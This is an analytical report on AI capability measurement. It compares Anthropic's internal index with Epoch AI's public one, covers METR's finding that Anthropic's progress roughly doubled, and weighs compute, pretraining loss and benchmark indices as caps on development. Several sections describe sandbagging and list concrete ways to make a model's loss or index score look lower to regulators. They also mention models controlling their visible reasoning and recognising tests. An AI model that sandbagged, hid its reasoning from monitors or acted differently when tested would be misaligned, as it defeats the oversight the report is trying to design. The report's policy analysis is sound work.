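METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) called on developers to disclose dangerous capabilities, explain how they decide whether to train more powerful models, and describe how they limit the risks of using models internally. It also asked for stronger whistleblower protections, since outsiders can't otherwise tell whether a company follows its policies. The disclosures would cover unreleased models too, but companies could keep some details secret for security reasons.

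Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks checking companies' safety claims is not enough, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce new evidence instead and publish as much of it as they can. Companies could then learn from each other's methods, and independent scientists could judge the investigators' work.

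That last benefit is hard to get when a company controls what investigators may publish. METR's assessment of Anthropic came out six weeks after Cotra's essay, with most of the best evidence missing. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask to see the full version.

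## How do developers' internal indices differ from public ones?

Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, called the AECI, which includes models that nobody outside the company can test. It introduced the index in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on tests and risks that it published with the model. The AECI uses Epoch AI's method but different benchmarks, and outsiders can't check most of the results.

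### Many tests, but few links to the public data

The AECI in that system card covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes on the card.

| | Public ECI | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 59 | Hundreds, mostly internal |
| Models | 264 | About 300 |
| Includes unreleased models | No | Yes |
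| Who can repeat the calculation | Anyone | Anthropic |

Few scores connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so the upper part of the scale is fragile. Suppose a Claude model has a capability of 140 on public tests and scores 50% on a new internal test. The fit then gives that test a difficulty of 140. A later Claude model that scores 80% has a capability of about 147 if the test's slope is 0.2, but about 149 if the slope is 0.16. Results from many companies' models help determine the slope of a popular public benchmark. With few connecting scores, an error in an internal test's slope can affect the estimates for every later model and for any test those models help calibrate.

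Anthropic also published less detail than Epoch AI does. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch AI, criticizes the early system cards for showing the results only as a plot. The consultant had to read the values off the plot.

### How Anthropic tests for a change of pace

Anthropic uses the AECI to check whether its models are improving faster than before. This matters because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research. Anthropic takes this to mean about twice the earlier rate of progress.

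Developers can also look for such a speedup by surveying employees, but this is weak evidence and, unlike a trend in test scores, depends on how productive people feel. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which relied on a survey about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, and recommended indicators that would give earlier warning.

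The AECI analysis is a slope-ratio test:

1. Calculate an AECI score for each Claude model, and keep the models that set a new record for Anthropic.
2. Pick one of these models as the breakpoint.
3. Measure how many points a year the record rose before the breakpoint and how many it rose afterward.
4. Divide the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio of 2 means that progress has doubled its pace.
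5. Repeat the test with a different breakpoint.

In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic reported results for two breakpoints:

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The ratios differ so much because there are so few models after the breakpoint. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months after Opus 4.6. If the later slope depends only on those two models, a one-point error in the gap between their scores changes the slope by about 6 points a year and the ratio by about 0.4. The ratio of 1.86 is more credible because it covers a longer period, but it also depends heavily on Mythos Preview.

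The distance from the old trend is easier to interpret. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, published nine days later, Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the trend line through its earlier record-setting models. That line rose 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of it.

#### What caused the jump

A slope ratio can show that progress has sped up, but not whether AI is responsible. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances in Mythos Preview and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without much help from AI. It acknowledged that this evidence was the hardest to support publicly because the details were commercially sensitive. It also said it didn't know whether the faster trend would continue.

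Anthropic's technical staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company estimated that this made overall progress less than twice as fast, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It said that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large.

If progress depends on productivity raised to a fixed power, Anthropic's estimate implies an exponent of about 0.19, so a fourfold gain in productivity would speed up progress by about 30%. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought the same gain would speed it up by about 75%. The exponent of 0.55 from Tadepalli's model gives a speedup of about 114%, which is over the threshold. The survey can't show which exponent is right, so whether a company crosses the threshold can depend on an assumption unrelated to the benchmark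 scores.

### Was the Mythos jump real?

Some commentators suspected that the jump partly reflected Anthropic's choice of tests. The company may optimize its models more for its own benchmarks than for those Epoch AI uses. The writer Ramez Naam used Claude to convert the scores to the public scale and found a less impressive jump. The conversion is weak evidence because its value for at least one older model, Claude 3 Opus, didn't match the public score.

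Epoch AI found in May that Claude models do better at software engineering than at math for their overall level, so an index with many coding tests would favor them. But a constant advantage would raise all Claude scores, not produce a jump at Mythos Preview. The choice of tests could explain the jump only if the internal benchmarks suited Mythos Preview better than they suited earlier Claude models.

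The next Claude model, Opus 4.7, was only 1 point above the old trend, or about four weeks ahead, which gave the skeptics some support. It didn't affect the slope ratio, because the test counts only models that set a record and Mythos Preview had already scored higher. The same was true of Opus 4.8 in May, which Anthropic (2026) judged less capable than Mythos Preview. Counting only record-setting models is reasonable for tracking the company's best model, but it lets one exceptional model keep the ratio high for months while weaker releases follow the old trend.

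In cybersecurity, there is good outside evidence for the jump. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, which mostly test whether a model can turn a software weakness into a working attack, and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in that skill. Those results can't confirm a jump in general capability, because a model could well improve more at hacking than at everything else.

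The public ECI doesn't show a similar jump for the industry as a whole. Claude Fable 5 set the record in June with a score of 162.5, almost exactly on Epoch AI's existing trend line. But OpenAI's models had held the record that spring, and a company that catches up with the leader improves faster than the leader. Anthropic could therefore have made a real jump without changing the industry's trend.

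The jump was probably real, but its size is uncertain. In April, nobody could tell whether it was a single step or the start of a faster trend, since both would have produced the same score for Mythos Preview. Distinguishing the two required later models, and the most informative of those were unreleased.

### METR's assessment of November 5, 2026

METR had access to Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

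The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a gradable result. News coverage tended to leave out this limit. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems twice as quickly as a year earlier.

#### The AECI trend

The AECI supplied most of the public evidence. According to *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, growth in AECI scores sped up on October 7, 2025, from about 15 points a year to about 29, or 1.9 times as fast. The 95% interval for that ratio is 1.5 to 2.8.

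*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. This is the scale problem that Lewis described. The same test results can mean that progress barely sped up or that its pace nearly tripled, depending on the size of a point at different levels of the scale.

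The ratio of the two yearly rates is also sensitive to errors in the scores near the bend. At 15 points a year, Anthropic's best score would have risen by about 24 points in the 19 months before October 2025, and at 29 points a year, it would have risen by 29 points in the following year. If the scores around the bend should have been 3 points higher, the earlier gain would be 27 points and the later one 26, and the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5. Brinsa mentions a related concern, that Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later pace look more impressive than it was.

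#### Why other companies' models lower the estimate

When METR included models from all developers, the speedup fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, perhaps because it has since become better at testing its models, in which case 1.9 overstates the speedup. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case their scores are a poor guide to how fast capability is improving, and 1.4 may be misleading.

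Anthropic may also have sped up more than its competitors. It was behind OpenAI in early 2026 and ahead by June, so some of its faster progress was catching up. In that case, the ratios of 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for the industry would both be correct. For policymakers, 1.4 is the better guide to the industry's pace, though 1.9 is more relevant to Anthropic's own threshold.

#### A single step or a lasting speedup

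Anthropic's August risk report suggested that new tools and evaluation methods might have caused a one-time step up in scores, with no lasting change of pace. To test this, METR fitted two trends to the scores of models up to Mythos 5, one with a single step and one with a lasting speedup. It then used each trend to predict the scores of four models left out of the fit: Opus 5.5 and three unreleased models it called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4.

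According to 新智元, predictions that assumed a lasting speedup were off by 1.9 points, and those that assumed a single step were off by 3.9. The lasting speedup did better in 81% of resamples. This is a much better test than checking which curve best fits old data. But it covers only four models from a few months, and an error in the many benchmarks they share would affect all of them. If Anthropic kept improving its testing methods over those months, that could also look like a lasting speedup.

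The unreleased models were decisive because the public releases alone were also consistent with a single step. Mowshowitz notes that the unreleased models' scores raised the estimated speedup to 1.9 times, from about 1.7 times in a Haiku model's system card.

#### Model 4 and the limits of its tests

Model 4 finished training in September or October and scored 178.6, compared with 174.5 for Opus 5.5 and 172.5 for Mythos 5.1. It scored above 50% on all 15 benchmarks it was tested on. Nine months earlier, Opus 4.6 had scored below 50% on many of them.

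An AECI score can therefore depend on far fewer tests than the "hundreds of benchmarks" in the index suggest. All 15 were also too easy to measure Model 4 with the greatest precision, which requires scores near 50%. Faulty tasks are a bigger problem at high scores, because a model that solves every valid task still can't reach 100%. METR found three benchmarks with broken or unusually hard tasks, and removing them raised Model 4's score by 1.1 points, to 179.7.

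The score also depends on Anthropic's computing budget. Model 4 read an average of 2.5 million tokens per task and wrote more than 70,000, and it read about 10 million on agentic coding tasks. METR thought a larger budget might have raised the score further. METR worked only from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models, so it could check Anthropic's analysis but not rerun the tests.

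#### The missing evidence

Anthropic's redactions included a table forecasting its future models' scores and the accompanying analysis. Those forecasts would have been especially useful because outsiders could later have compared them with the actual scores.

According to Brinsa, METR said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check, but called the details commercially sensitive.

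Mowshowitz reads the assessment as a hint that the hidden evidence is stronger than the public case. That may be right, since METR's conclusion didn't depend on the AECI alone. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it.

### The August risk report and the factor of two

On the same day, METR published a review of what Anthropic had told the public in August. In its public risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also said the true figure could plausibly be above two.

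METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". "Less than two" is accurate for 1.97, but it can suggest that the figure is well below two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because an early warning should come before the risk is high.

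A threshold of two is difficult to apply to a measurement with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic will probably act late if it waits until it is confident the speedup is above two, but it may respond to noise if it acts as soon as two is plausible. Its policy could reduce this problem by stating in advance how likely a crossing has to be before the company acts. Otherwise, the company has to decide how to interpret the uncertainty after seeing the result.

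### Public and internal scores for the same models

In December 2026, Kaplan published charts that show Anthropic's capability scores next to pretraining loss, which the company measures before reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from another Chinese technology outlet, gives the AECI values from those charts. Here they are with the public scores for the same models:

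| Model | Public ECI | Date of public score | AECI, December 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | Fixed | 130 | 0 |
| o1 | 142.7 | September 2026 | 142.5 | −0.2 |
| o3 | 147 | September 2026 | 149 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | September 2026 | 169.9 | 7.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | October 2026 | 174.6 | 8.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | November 2026 | 179.4 | 5.4 |

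Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the same score on both indices, so the AECI appears to keep at least one of Epoch AI's anchors. o1's scores on the two indices are also close. The scores differ much more for the newest Claude models, where the internal tests have more influence and both scales are far from their anchors.

Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's use different benchmarks, and a point on one need not equal a point on the other, so subtracting the scores doesn't show how much Anthropic's index favors its own models. The public scores in the table also come from different fits, because Epoch AI switched to its Bayesian method between the scores for Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. That switch probably explains why the difference between the two indices shrank.

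For the same reason, we cannot reliably convert an internal score into a public one. For an unreleased model with an AECI of 186.3, subtracting the difference for Fable 5.1 gives a public score of about 178, while subtracting the difference for Fable 5.2 gives about 181. At 14 points a year, that gap equals more than two months of progress, and both estimates may be wrong.

AECI scores can also change from one publication to the next. Opus 5.5 scored 174.5 in METR's assessment and 177.4 a month later. Anthropic may have refitted the index or tested the model differently. Either way, comparing METR's score for Model 4 with a December score for another model would be a mistake.

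#### Three unreleased models

Kaplan's charts include three models that Anthropic had not released by early December. The table compares them with Claude models that came out in the same months, using the values from 机器之心:

| Month | Released model | AECI | Unreleased model's AECI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 174.6 | 175.8 | 1.2 |
| September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | 177.4 | 181.8 | 4.4 |
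| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 179.4 | 186.3 | 6.9 |

The September model may be the one METR called Model 4. If so, its score rose by 3.2 points between the two publications, close to the 2.9-point rise for Opus 5.5. A new fit that shifted the scores of all the leading models would explain both changes.

The November model is the most capable model Anthropic uses internally. At METR's estimate of 29 points a year, its lead over Fable 5.2 equals about three months of progress. These scores come from the same index, so the comparison is sounder than one between the AECI and the ECI. The gap between released and unreleased models grew over these four months, but three pairs are too few to show a trend, especially because each gap depends on when Anthropic released a model.

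#### Unequal settings

The charts also include OpenAI's models, but Anthropic tested those with the publicly available setup and Claude with its own best internal setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, 3 points below Fable 5.2, while the two roughly tie on the public ECI.

Settings alone could explain a gap that large. In Epoch AI's early data, turning on extended reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by more than 4 points. Anthropic may have had no choice but to compare scores from different setups, since it can't use OpenAI's internal tools, but the comparison still doesn't show which company has the better model. A fairer chart would also score each Claude model with the public setup.

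### Are private tests harder or easier to game?

Like other private benchmarks, Anthropic's internal tests are hard for rivals to train on. Anthropic also runs the tests itself, so it doesn't have to rely on results that other developers chose to publish.

Anthropic chooses the tests and sees the results while developing its models. If it tries ten equally good versions of a model and each score has a typical error of 1 point, the highest-scoring one will look about 1.5 points better than it is. The company may also create training tasks for the skills its tests measure, since it presumably tests for the skills it wants its models to have. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and outsiders can't check how closely they resemble the benchmarks.

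This kind of optimization affects the level of the scores more than their growth. If Anthropic inflates every model's score by 3 points, the slope stays the same. For inflation alone to raise the slope from 15 to 29 points a year, it would have to grow by 14 points each year. If scores are near 50%, raising a model's results by 20 percentage points on every test adds only about 4 index points. Tuning is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase, but it could explain part of it, especially combined with better testing methods.

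The public ECI allows a rough check on the AECI. From Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2 in November, the AECI rose by 9.5 points and the public ECI rose by 11.5, or about 8.5 if the switch to the Bayesian method added 3 points, as it did for GPT-6 Astra. Tests that Anthropic didn't choose therefore show nearly the same improvement. This is reassuring about the recent trend, but the comparison covers only five months and the correction for the new method is a guess.

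It is unclear whether Claude's internal scores are too high in absolute terms or the scores from before October 2025 were too low. Anthropic could help by calculating the slope ratio twice, once with only external benchmarks and once with only internal ones, and could publish both ratios without revealing any benchmark questions. If the internal ratio were much higher, optimization or a change in the kinds of skills tested would be a likely explanation.

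Anthropic has conflicting incentives. 新智元 reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and high scores could attract investors. But a slope ratio above two could trigger obligations under its own policy. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the ratio of 4.28 for Mythos Preview alongside the ratio of 1.86, which is below that threshold. However, outsiders can't tell whether it tried other sets of tests and left out the results.

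The embedded evaluators that Anthropic plans to admit could check a developer's internal index if they could see the list of tests, the results for every version of a model, and the dates when the testing setup changed. They could also keep some of their own tests hidden from the developers. An evaluator who saw only the final scores would catch arithmetic mistakes but not a biased choice of benchmarks.

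### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

As of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have published an internal index like the AECI. Either company may have one, since Epoch AI's code is public.

OpenAI has published a different measure, pretraining loss. On November 22, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the losses for the company's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and for an unreleased model from November. The unreleased model's loss on OpenAI's own code was 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A lower loss means better predictions, so OpenAI also has an internal model that is ahead of its public ones in at least this respect. But Anthropic has no ECI data for that model, and the difference in loss can't be converted into index points.

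After Anthropic published its figures, some people online called on Google to do the same. Even if all three companies released an index, ranking them would mean little unless they ran the same tests under the same conditions. Each company's figures would be more useful for tracking its own progress over time, if it reported any change in its tests and recalculated the older scores.

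## Could an index be used to limit or pace AI development?

A high score helps a developer sell a model. If a high score also meant delaying the model or accepting special rules, the developer would have a reason to show regulators a low one. It could do this by running the test at low effort for the regulator, while still using maximum effort for the results it publishes at launch.

Deliberately doing worse on a test than one could is usually called sandbagging. A model may do this on its own, but a limit based on an index also gives the developer a reason to do it, by testing the model badly or training it to score lower.

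Developers might underreport their models' capability to avoid limits tied to an index. Regulators already face this problem in other fields. For example, *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2026) mentions firms that underreport their workforce to avoid legal obligations. Underreported capability would be harder to detect, because an inspector can count employees but not capability.

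Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, base their theory of sandbagging on an asymmetry: capabilities "can be concealed but not counterfeited". A strong model can fail a hard problem on purpose, but a weak one can't solve it on purpose. A score above a limit is therefore good evidence that the model is over it. A score below the limit means little until someone has checked how hard the tester tried. (Leaked benchmarks are an exception, since a weak model can recite the answers, but no developer would want that under a limit.)

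### Three possible measures

A limit could apply to training compute, to pretraining loss or to a composite index.

| | Training compute | Pretraining loss | Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it is known | Before training starts | During pretraining | After reinforcement learning and testing |
| What it misses | Better methods and data | Gains from reinforcement learning | Skills that no benchmark covers |
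| How to make it look lower | Use more efficient methods, or shift computing power to experiments and synthetic data | Change the end of training, the training objective or the data format | Test with weak settings, or don't test |
| What that costs the developer | Research effort it would mostly spend anyway | Almost nothing | Sales, if customers get the weak version, and otherwise little |

A limit on compute can be applied earliest, because a developer has to plan a training run before starting it. But a fixed limit gets weaker every year, even if every developer complies. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two.

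Loss comes later but is closer to what the model can do. It is an average over a text that the model did not see in training:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i, given the tokens before it)

N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 100% would have a loss of 0. Perplexity is e^loss, so loss is also called log-perplexity. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

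An index comes last. By the time anyone can calculate it, the model exists and the company may already be using it.

### OpenAI's proposal

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, first called for coordinated limits on AI development in an essay in September 2026. According to Mink's *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*, Pachocki wanted voluntary commitments to become mandatory standards that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce.

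The essay didn't settle what to measure. Pachocki proposed perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026. Under this proposal, developers would agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI.

The main reason for using loss is that Pachocki thinks most other techniques only harness what a model has learned from predicting text. 机器之心 also summarizes the practical reasons. Loss condenses broad capability into one number, doesn't saturate as easily as a benchmark, and can give warning of abilities that nobody has tested for yet. It is also available before reinforcement learning, which may bring its own risks.

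Pachocki matched the losses of OpenAI's models with the abilities that came with them. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which was enough for fluent conversation and the first ChatGPT. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists GPT-4 at about 0.91 and a later model, at about 0.76, that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

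These pairings were made after the fact. They show that lower losses came with new abilities at OpenAI, but nobody had predicted which ability would appear at which loss, so the forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 is mostly an extrapolation.

Pachocki also named four problems with the proposal, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list:

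- It is hard to compare losses between companies.
- A loss doesn't correspond to a specific danger that someone could test for.
- It leaves out progress made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows the lowest loss that is possible.

The first problem is that the losses companies publish can't be compared. Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, but each company used its own data and units. Companies also split text into tokens differently, and a model that reads longer tokens has more to predict each time. A common limit would need a shared dataset and a unit such as loss per character. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could set this up fairly easily.

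### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Both companies want to avoid recursive self-improvement (AI systems developing better AI systems) without human oversight. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures, but he argued that using loss as a limit has three drawbacks.

#### Equal loss, unequal capability

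The first argument uses OpenAI's losses and the scores of the same models on Anthropic's internal index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss hardly changed, but the index score rose by 22 points, equal to about a year and a half of progress at the industry's recent pace. Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

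The same is true of Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. The pattern doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of tests, because the public ECI has similar scores for o1 and o3.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. A low loss shows that a model is at least fairly capable, but a limit requires a guarantee that a model is weak, which a high loss doesn't provide.

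This is the strongest of the three arguments. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes much the same point using OpenAI's chart. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite coming out almost three years apart, so a loss limit set just below GPT-4's level would have barely restrained most of OpenAI's progress in those years.

#### Loss is cheap to worsen

Kaplan's second argument is about sandbagging. According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists several changes that make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model:

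- Developers normally make smaller and smaller adjustments to the model toward the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. They could change that schedule.
- They could add other training goals, or switch to a method such as text diffusion, which doesn't predict one token after another.
- They could let the format of the test data drift away from the format of the training data.

Customers don't choose a model for its pretraining loss, so none of this hurts sales. Kaplan argues that a developer can lower an index score only by making the product worse or reporting false results, and that an auditor could detect a false report more easily.

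A developer could make a model look weaker than it is by distorting its results only slightly. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November had a loss of 0.225. Raising that by 0.012, or about 5%, would make it look no better than Fable 5.2.

Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. If it gives zero probability to tokens containing Z, its loss is infinite on any test text where one occurs, because the formula takes the logarithm of that probability. Auditors would spot this trick at once. They would find it harder to judge whether a company was manipulating the measure if it started predicting several tokens at a time or changed how it splits text, since it may have good technical reasons for doing so.

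Auditors would have to read the training code and inspect the data to catch the subtler tricks. They could also briefly train the model further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. Larsen and colleagues expect that the worst cheating would be discovered and that the standard could improve over time.

#### More reinforcement learning

If a limit covered only pretraining, developers could take a smaller pretrained model and put much more effort into reinforcement learning. They could even move ordinary text prediction into the later stage, where the limit doesn't apply.

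Kaplan thinks this would be less safe. Any one of Anthropic's thousands of reinforcement learning environments can teach a model bad behavior if it rewards the wrong thing. As evidence, Kaplan published results from an automated audit of four models that went through later training at the same time. A lower score means less misaligned behavior:

| Model, from the smallest pretrained model to the largest | Misalignment score |
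|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The models with stronger pretraining behaved better, but this only weakly supports the argument. The comparison includes only four models, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was in a test, as Kaplan acknowledges. Under a limit, a developer would choose between a small pretrained model with very heavy reinforcement learning and a large one with less, and the audit doesn't compare these options. Testing that would require two equally capable models, one from each approach.

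OpenAI has the opposite worry, that a model with better pretraining can do more without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for people to monitor. Kaplan concedes that OpenAI has found this in its own models, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 has more control over its written reasoning than earlier models had. But Kaplan answers that the AI systems used as monitors also benefit from better pretraining. Neither company has published evidence that settles which effect is larger.

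#### What happens while a limit holds

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another point from Anthropic's reply. Companies could spend the time under a limit finding better ways to train models, then use them all at once when the limit ended or one company broke it.

Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone added about 0.3 units of capability a year, or 7 ECI points. After a six-month limit, the next model could therefore jump by about 3.5 points from methods developed in the meantime, and by more if research has sped up since 2025.

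Larsen and colleagues note that almost every way of slowing AI down has this problem. They still think a loss limit would do more good than harm, because the delay gives people time and the limit might last or end gradually. They would prefer to restrict research on training methods as well. They doubt that a loss limit is enough on its own, since they find it plausible that later training could already turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers.

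### Could a developer hide capability from an index?

Kaplan is right that a company can't easily sell a strong model and pass it off as weak. Anyone can buy access to Fable 5.2 and test it at full effort. The argument is much less convincing for models that a company doesn't release.

Since scores depend on elicitation, a developer could report an internal model's score at low effort while its researchers used it at high effort. This would not make the product worse, and the report would be accurate but incomplete.

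Weak elicitation can also happen without any intent to deceive. METR thought that Anthropic's Model 4 might have scored higher with a larger computing budget. An auditor would struggle to distinguish a developer that saved money on testing from one that wanted a low score.

If a limit were based on ECI scores, a developer could benefit from understating its model's capabilities. For a model that scores near 50% on every benchmark, lowering each result by 20 percentage points would reduce its ECI score by about 4 points. At a growth rate of 14 points a year, that would hide more than three months of progress.

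A developer could also choose not to test the model. Outsiders know how far Anthropic's internal models are ahead of Fable 5.2 only because Anthropic published their scores. Leaving an unreleased model untested would not disappoint customers, because it has none. Unreleased models also matter most for recursive self-improvement, because a company can use them for AI research before anyone outside hears of them.

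An index limit would therefore need rules about testing as well as a maximum score. The rules would have to state which models a company must test, how soon after training, and with how much computing power. Compute or loss could trigger the testing requirement. For example, a company might have to test every model trained with more than a certain number of operations.

The limit would also have to use a frozen version of the index. Opus 5.5 went from 174.5 to 177.4 on Anthropic's index within about a month, possibly because the index was refit. Under a limit of 176, the model could have become illegal without being changed.

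### When loss and the index disagree

Two days after OpenAI published its figures, METR analyzed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), fitting a line with one bend to the losses of OpenAI's released models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. The factor depends on the fitting method, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as about four to ten.

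OpenAI would go from its November model's 0.732 to 0.70, the upper end of Pachocki's window, by early February 2027 at the new pace, or by spring 2028 at the old pace.

Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a matching break. If the ECI rose by about 14 points a year throughout, each 0.01 fall in OpenAI's loss corresponded to a rise of about 6 ECI points before February 2026 and about 1 point after it. This comparison is rough because the ECI trend includes other companies' models. Still, someone who had used the 2025 figures to set a loss limit would have badly misjudged how much capability it allowed in 2026.

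Techkoll describes a possible explanation that three METR researchers offered on December 5. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning. OpenAI's models may have improved mostly at using extra output for some years and mostly at predicting text in 2026. The indices let models write as much as they need, so they would reflect both kinds of improvement and could rise steadily while the loss curve bent. METR published this as a preliminary note, with less review than its reports.

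gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks loss fell suddenly because OpenAI was catching up. In this account, OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the recent pace may not last.

Measurement error could also be the cause. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change from GPT-4 to GPT-4o in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens, but that wouldn't explain a break in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little test data. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve.

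Anthropic's losses also fell faster in 2026, but the speedup was much smaller than OpenAI's and depends on an unreleased model. From Claude 1 in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, losses fell from 0.313 to 0.279, or about 0.018 a year. From Mythos Preview in April 2026 to the strongest internal model in November, they fell from 0.250 to 0.225, or about 0.043 a year. METR also found the change less clear at Anthropic. It seems likely that pretraining improved faster at both companies in 2026, and that OpenAI's sevenfold figure partly reflects how slow its earlier progress was.

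The index may also have missed the groundbreaking mathematics that Pachocki links with a loss of about 0.76. An average over dozens of benchmarks may hardly change when models start solving problems that no benchmark contains.

### What the law measures

According to 机器之心, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define a frontier model as one whose training compute exceeded 10^26 operations, and both impose safety duties on its developer.

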